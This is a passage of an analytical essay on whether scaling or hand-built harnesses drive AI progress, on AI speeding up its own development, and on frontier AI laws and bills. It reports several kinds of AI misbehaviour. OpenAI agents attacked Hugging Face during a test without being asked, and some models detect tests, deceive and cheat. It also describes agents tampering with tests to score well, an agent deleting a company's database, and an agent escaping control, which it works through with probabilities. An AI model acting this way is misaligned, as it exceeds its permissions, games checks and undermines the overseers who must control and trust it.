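Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code's harness, but not the model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus singled out print.ts, a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He described it as classical symbolic AI and concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

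The number of branches is weak evidence for Marcus's claim, since a payroll program can also have hundreds of if-then branches without being considered artificial intelligence. The strength of his case depends on what the branches do. It would be strong if they worked out how to fix a bug, but if they mostly decide whether a command needs the user's permission, the model is still solving the problem. Infobae cites an estimate by researchers at two universities, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and UCL in London, that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around the basic agent loop. The estimate shows how much ordinary software an agent needs, but not how much that software improves the agent's performance. Measuring the improvement requires running the same model in different harnesses.

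ARC Prize has done this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its choice. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. The November figures below come from Infobae.

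| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The harness strongly affects the score. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

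But the adapter adds memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that after every move the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. These settings contain no rules about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, distinguishes such general settings from harnesses built for the benchmark.

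Harnesses built for a particular game have a worse record. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-made harness that scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, as Sutton would have expected. A better example for Marcus is a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to TNW, it took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

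Supporters of scaling reply that a harness only helps a model that is already capable. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 support them, because they rose while the harness stayed the same, so added software can't explain the rise. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month and Astra reached 62.7% in September. By November the best score was 81.2%, according to Infobae.

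It is still unclear what changed in the models. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* could only suggest plausible causes, such as more reinforcement learning and better-labelled data. Supporters count reinforcement learning as scaling, and Amodei's hypothesis includes it. But it takes a lot of human work, because people have to build the practice environments and decide what to reward. Patel's point about Excel applies here. If developers have to build practice for each new skill, they are still putting human knowledge into the system, through the training instead of the code.

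Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code from its harness with every new model, according to Infobae. Apart from the visual interface, almost everything left is for security, permissions and automatic checks. So the parts that made up for a weak model seem to be temporary, though the team has kept those that hold an agent within its limits.

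Fixed rules can also provide guarantees that training has not. In August 2024, OpenAI wanted a model to produce answers in an exact format. Training alone got it to 93% on the company's test, and it reached 100% only when OpenAI added a rule that blocked any output outside the format. Such a rule has a narrow effect, because a correctly formatted answer can still be false.

### Symbols that a network learns to use

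Both sides can find support in one aspect of the ARC-AGI-3 results. In the standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets models run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model moving patrols, then compared its predictions with what happened.

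Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But nobody at OpenAI or ARC Prize had to write the shorthand for those games. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and this looks like an example. Marcus can fairly claim he was right that symbols are useful, but the result counts against any stronger claim that people must build them in.

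He added that the key question is how robust the ability is. ARC Prize, also cautious, does not claim that Astra is AGI and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%, but TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that the model repeats steps in loops and stops during long tasks to ask strange questions. These are second-hand anecdotes, but a perfect score on closed games wouldn't rule out such failures.

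Built-in structure works best with small budgets and well-defined problems. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of blocks one at a time. A system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural system. It also succeeded 78% of the time on a four-block version it had not seen, where the neural systems failed completely. But a planner can contain all of the puzzle's few fixed rules, while nobody can write down all the rules of a task like customer service.

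Case and Danger built a program with no neural network, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. The program and the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24% together scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Large models now solve over 90%, using far more computing power. These results are consistent with Sutton's claim that hand-built knowledge helps early and matters less as computing power grows, but one benchmark can't show whether the pattern holds everywhere.

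### Doubts within deep learning

Some researchers who built their careers on neural networks also doubt that scaling current models will be enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Marcus's "wall" article in 2022, but he has long argued that predicting text is a poor route to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn to predict how the world responds to actions. When he joined a company working on reasoning and world models in January 2026, Marcus declared LeCun's "180" complete in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*. That overstates their agreement, because LeCun wants a network to learn its model of the world, which doesn't require people to write the rules.

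Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading champion of scale, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. He complained mainly that models were unreliable. They did well on difficult tests but generalised much worse than people, and a coding model asked to fix one bug might introduce a second, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such models to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests but is less useful at work than a classmate who practised for 100. Amodei expects the same kind of training, applied more broadly, to solve the problem.

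Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier because of better data and training methods. Her argument weakens the case for building larger models, but better methods might still make systems reliable, and with less compute.

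Infobae also cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 specialists thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question was not about reliability, and most of the gains on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath came after the survey.

### What each side would have to predict

Both sides now use their terms so broadly that each can claim almost any improvement as support. To make the dispute testable, supporters of scaling would have to predict a result with the harness held fixed. They could predict that each generation of models will fail less often across repeated runs and reworded requests, including on tasks that no program can score, and won't get worse at jobs the previous generation did well. They should also expect models to need less help from their harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, the provider's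 harness added 37 points for Astra, 18 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 35 for Gemini 4 Carbon, so there is no clear trend yet.

Marcus would have to say where improvement will stop. He could predict that the failure rate of models in a minimal harness will level off at a stated figure, while systems with hand-written rules keep improving on the same tasks with the same computing budget. He could also test his doubt about Astra's symbols by changing one rule halfway through a game. If the model keeps following the old rule while a system with a built-in planner adapts, that would be good evidence for his view.

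Both sides would also need to say what error rate would be low enough for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions in a hospital.

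## The case for regulation from systems that are hard to control

Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block AI models, including his own company's, largely because he expects scaling to keep working. He argued for this in three essays in 2026: *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November.

He argues that AI systems' capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to verify how the systems will behave. A developer that slows down alone to work on verification falls behind competitors, and some possible failures are irreversible. He concludes that an outside body must be able to test the systems and stop them.

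Each step of the argument rules out an easier solution. If verification kept up, developers could find the problems themselves. If competition didn't punish caution, a careful company could wait until it had found them. And if people could undo every failure, courts and customers could deal with AI the way they deal with most faulty products.

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei asked for less regulation than he does now because he feared that laws written in advance would miss the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required disclosure. Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI could threaten computer security on a national scale.

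### Capability and the means of checking it

Two developments alarmed Amodei in the summer of 2026. AI was advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Then a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

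Developers can check a model by examining its network or observing its behaviour, but both methods have limits. Amodei admits that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside these models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

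Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when Marcus signed the letter calling for one. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can deceive and cheat, and researchers can learn from studying them. He believes that even one or two extra years of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

The first step in this argument is the claim that developers' ability to verify a model's behaviour is falling behind its capability. Researchers track capability with dozens of benchmarks, but there is no agreed measure of verification, so the claim is a judgement by people close to the work, supported by incidents that surprised developers.

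### The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It accepts donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, its researchers studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff.

METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Accounting for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports.

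METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.2 without AI's help.

People still run the research, and Anthropic's staff mainly use models as assistants. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Even researchers who write code 12 times faster may have to wait for experiments to finish.

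In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried another method, starting from Anthropic's report that it was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that this implied each researcher's output had more than doubled, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up were lower than METR's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic published its estimates in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was 1.7 times.

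Anthropic did not claim a doubling in September, and METR reported nearly one in November, but the two positions are consistent. METR had more recent data, and its interval still extended down to 1.5. Its result doesn't establish a sustained doubling, since it is based on about a year of scores, and METR warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work.

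Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the acceleration on their own. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Acceleration of that kind can happen without any AI doing research. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could still argue in November that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

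METR has also criticised Anthropic's reports on the subject. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR said the report relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR later said that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

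But METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed, and the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

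METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and had little confidence in this conclusion. There is strong evidence that AI is helping to speed up AI research at one company, but it doesn't show whether the research will keep accelerating or settle at a new, faster pace.

### What happens to a developer that slows down alone

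Marcus's complaint about incentives was that companies don't pay for the harm they cause. The problem Amodei describes would remain even for a company willing to pay, because its competitors would keep developing AI while it spent time on safety.

Amodei thinks good examples can partly overcome this, and calls the effect a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

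Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

That difference fits his argument that competition limits what one company will do. It also fits the less flattering explanation that Anthropic is asking for a rule it doesn't want to follow yet. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the postponement, because Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new dates. Anthropic did mention a delay in its stock market filing, though, and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

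Even companies willing to limit their progress may need the government's help, because agreeing with competitors to do so could break competition law. Amodei therefore wants an exemption. He also argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

If competition keeps an American company from slowing down alone, it may do the same to the United States, and Donald Trump has used competition with China as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would give American companies a larger lead and let them use some of it to work on safety, but only while the lead lasts.

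### Failures that nobody can undo

Amodei compares today's AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if someone designs or uses them badly. Regulators can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug after the first deaths. He thinks the most powerful AI may eventually be closer to nuclear material. It would then threaten humanity and need stricter measures than he proposes now.

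If a thief copies a model's parameters, the developer can't undo the theft, and switching off its own copy doesn't affect the stolen one. An agent that copied itself to other computers would create the same problem. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents "now and in the future", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

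Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow safety rules, but he doesn't think liability is enough. A company that caused several hundred billion dollars of damage might be unable to pay, and no payment could reverse a permanent loss of control.

This step depends more on extrapolation than the others. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In his forecast, the agents become more capable but keep the same faults. Someone who expects better training to reduce those faults will extrapolate less harm from the same incident.

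### The power to test and to stop

In June, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a computing power threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other risks worse. The government could block a model's release only because of those risks, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

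His November proposal also covers what companies do before release. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either activity. Covering this stage fits METR's findings, since the public could not use the models behind the acceleration. It would also fill the gap in Marcus's plan, which applies mainly to systems with many users.

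He also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. The evaluators could see how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own rules, which a tester with only the finished model can't. Anthropic has committed to this, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) says he thinks evaluators have not received the full access companies promised.

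The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If each model immediately helps build the next, every improvement speeds up the following one. A mandatory gap limits how often this can happen. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

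If nobody can reliably verify how a frontier model will behave, the outside testers in all these plans can't either. When their findings are inconclusive, most models will go ahead if the government has to prove danger, and the government could block almost anything if the developer has to prove safety. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects contested judgement calls either way but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

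### Pacing or a ban

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and he thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. His model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

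These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they measure only the time gained. Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how people use it. Amodei said the postponement had helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Lifland and Amodei mainly disagree about how long the safety work will take. If one or two more years are enough, the American lead over China might cover much of the delay. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than that lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

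Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. An agreement that included China would address only the danger of falling behind, so Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna wants to stop recursive self-improvement and to make companies criminally liable when their systems break the law.

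A ban would also require testers. Casar describes his target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", and they would have to decide whether a given system met that description, preferably before its developer finished building it. A ban on self-improvement would have to specify which uses of AI in AI development it prohibits, because companies have long used AI for small tasks such as filtering training data.

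### How the two cases for regulation compare

Marcus and Amodei disagree about whether scaling will make AI systems reliable. How much oversight a system needs depends on its reliability, but also on whether it can take consequential actions, such as moving money or changing its successor's code, without a person checking them first.

| | A person checks before anything important happens | The system takes consequential actions itself |
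|---|---|---|
| Scaling does not cure unreliability | Published error rates and liability for harm | Marcus's case: outside review for the intended use, limited permissions, monitoring and a power to withdraw the system |
| Scaling cures unreliability | Disclosure, and tests for abilities that would help an attacker | Amodei's case: outside tests of control, evaluators inside the company, and a power to block training and internal use as well as release |

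If training has taught an agent to get a high score by tampering with the test, greater reliability makes the agent harder to control because it will tamper more consistently. Reliable systems that only give advice also need some testing, since the person checking the advice may be planning a cyberattack.

The same model can belong in different cells. A coding model that suggests changes for a programmer to approve belongs on the left. It moves to the right when the programmer lets it change the live system, or when its developer uses it to run research without close supervision.

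A regulator can act before the scaling dispute is settled. Nobody knows for certain which row of the table is correct, but a regulator can find out what a system has permission to do. Both rows on the right-hand side call for outside checks and a power to intervene, although the tests would differ. As systems improve, fewer may fall on the left-hand side, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

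### Whether a system can be both incompetent and dangerous

One objection to making the two cases together is that critics of AI should decide whether it is useless or dangerous, since a system that invents citations and can't label a bicycle seems unlikely to escape human control.

An incompetent system can do harm without planning to if somebody gives it too much power. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with one bad command, using access its owner had given it.

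A system that usually fails can still be dangerous if one success is enough to cause harm. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer network at each attempt. It would be too unreliable for anyone who needed it to work on demand. But over 500 independent attempts, its chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. An attacker can ignore the failed attempts if they take few resources and nobody notices them.

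The objection is stronger against scenarios that need a long series of successes. Small error rates compound over any long task, including an agent's attempt to escape its developer's control. If the escape took 1,000 steps and each carried a 1% chance of a mistake that exposed the agent, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance were 0.1%, it would succeed more than a third of the time. Unreliability therefore gives some protection against the worst outcomes Amodei fears, but the greater reliability his own company is working towards would remove that protection.

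## What the laws and bills require of developers

As of December 2026, no American law written for frontier models requires a model to pass an outside test before release. The laws in force mainly require developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. Stricter regulation would leave fewer safety decisions to developers.

In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others set out what they consider the minimum (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards written by the government, independent audits that companies can't refuse, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

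### California's law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of that law.

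California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places additional duties on developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, how it protects the model's parameters from theft and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The law lists these topics but leaves the content to the company, so a developer can comply by setting itself an undemanding threshold and keeping to it. The company must also report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but the law does not appear to require it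 to use any.

The law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework and barring it from making materially false or misleading statements about doing so. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law.

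*Trust but Verify*, a report Ziosi (2026) co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design the precautions and then tries to check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and a response to recursive self-improvement.

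In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The law takes effect in January 2027, but the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to set the application requirements and criteria.

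SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations. Those that do can pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law gives developers a modest reason to volunteer, because an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, although it doesn't settle the case.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

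New York and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires.

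The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

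The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can restrict the model's sale in the EU, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

### What Washington has done without a new law

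President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out using the scheme for mandatory licensing or approval.

Ten days later, access to two Anthropic models stopped anyway. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic attributed this to restrictions under US export controls. The government lifted them on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. So a developer could lose access to its market for more than two weeks with no frontier AI law in place, and so no AI-specific standard that the government had to meet or the company could satisfy.

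On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment rather than the penalty California can impose on a company that breaks its published framework.

### The main proposals of autumn 2026

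The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. It would cover developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties would depend on their size. These duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The News International reports that the government could also halt the deployment of dangerous models. The regulator would receive unredacted assessments, but according to PolicyRisk, the public could not obtain them through freedom-of-information requests.

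In August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, FRONTIER Act co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language in the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. She published a summary on 19 November, but not the full text.

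On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. Under the outline, the government could stop a model in an emergency. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so there is no bill yet.

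Newsom's advisers published their recommendations a day earlier. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to write baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under their recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. These powers are stronger than those in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier, though the legislature would still have to approve them.

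Anthropic has also written a bill and circulated it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, bases its account of the bill's coverage on a framework that Anthropic published in June.

| | Who is covered | What is tested, and by whom | Who can block a model | On what showing | Effect on other laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 calculations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, by the developer | Nobody | None | Overrides newer city and county rules |
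| FRONTIER Act (bill under revision) | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with duties that depend on size | Catastrophic risk, with independent audits | The federal government | That the model is dangerous | First version bars new state duties in three areas; revision overrides only weaker state laws |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, with outside checks | The federal government, in an emergency | Serious and immediate danger | States can go further |
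| Anthropic's draft (private) | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Serious risks, by the developer and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent danger above a set size, from one of three causes | Overrides some state laws |
| Newsom's advisers (recommendations) | AI companies in California | Compliance with state standards, by independent testers | The state, in an emergency | An emergency | Would become state law |

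The ban that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders propose doesn't fit the table, because no test result would allow a company to release a "superintelligent" system. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops one.

### What Anthropic's draft would let the government block

News reports have concentrated on two figures in Anthropic's draft, $1 billion in damage and 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft is private, and much of the coverage relies on a copy that Politico obtained. The accounts agree on those figures, and they also say that a block would require the danger to be imminent and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

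Anthropic's draft takes these figures from SB 53, a California disclosure law, where they help define the risks that a large developer has to assess and describe. The draft uses them to limit the power to stop a model. Under SB 53, a risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but it needn't be imminent. SB 53 also covers more causes than the draft, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft and extortion if a model commits them without meaningful human oversight.

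Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, an outside evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. It could not suspend the model alone, and no other federal agency could suspend it. If that restriction extends to export controls, the government would need a judge's approval to repeat what it did in June.

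In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei asks for considerably more than this draft contains. Besides the powers over training and internal use, Common Dreams lists mandatory safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before taking its models further. A company that fell short would have to stop even if nobody could show that a disaster was imminent.

### Who has to prove what, and by when

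Several narrower bills differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one of them, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release so the agency could check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and that developers could generally deploy the model only if they followed the agency's recommendations.

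If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could deploy the model. An understaffed agency would therefore let through models that a true licence requirement would have delayed. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also want compulsory testing before release, but they would place it in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

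Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to full licensing. AI companies would need a public charter to operate and would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in government testing facilities before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress and that every charter would need renewal after ten years. Jayapal has published a framework but has not introduced a bill, and the framework doesn't define an "AI company".

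The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to restrict or shut down their systems once something had gone wrong. Companies would have to preserve the ability to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

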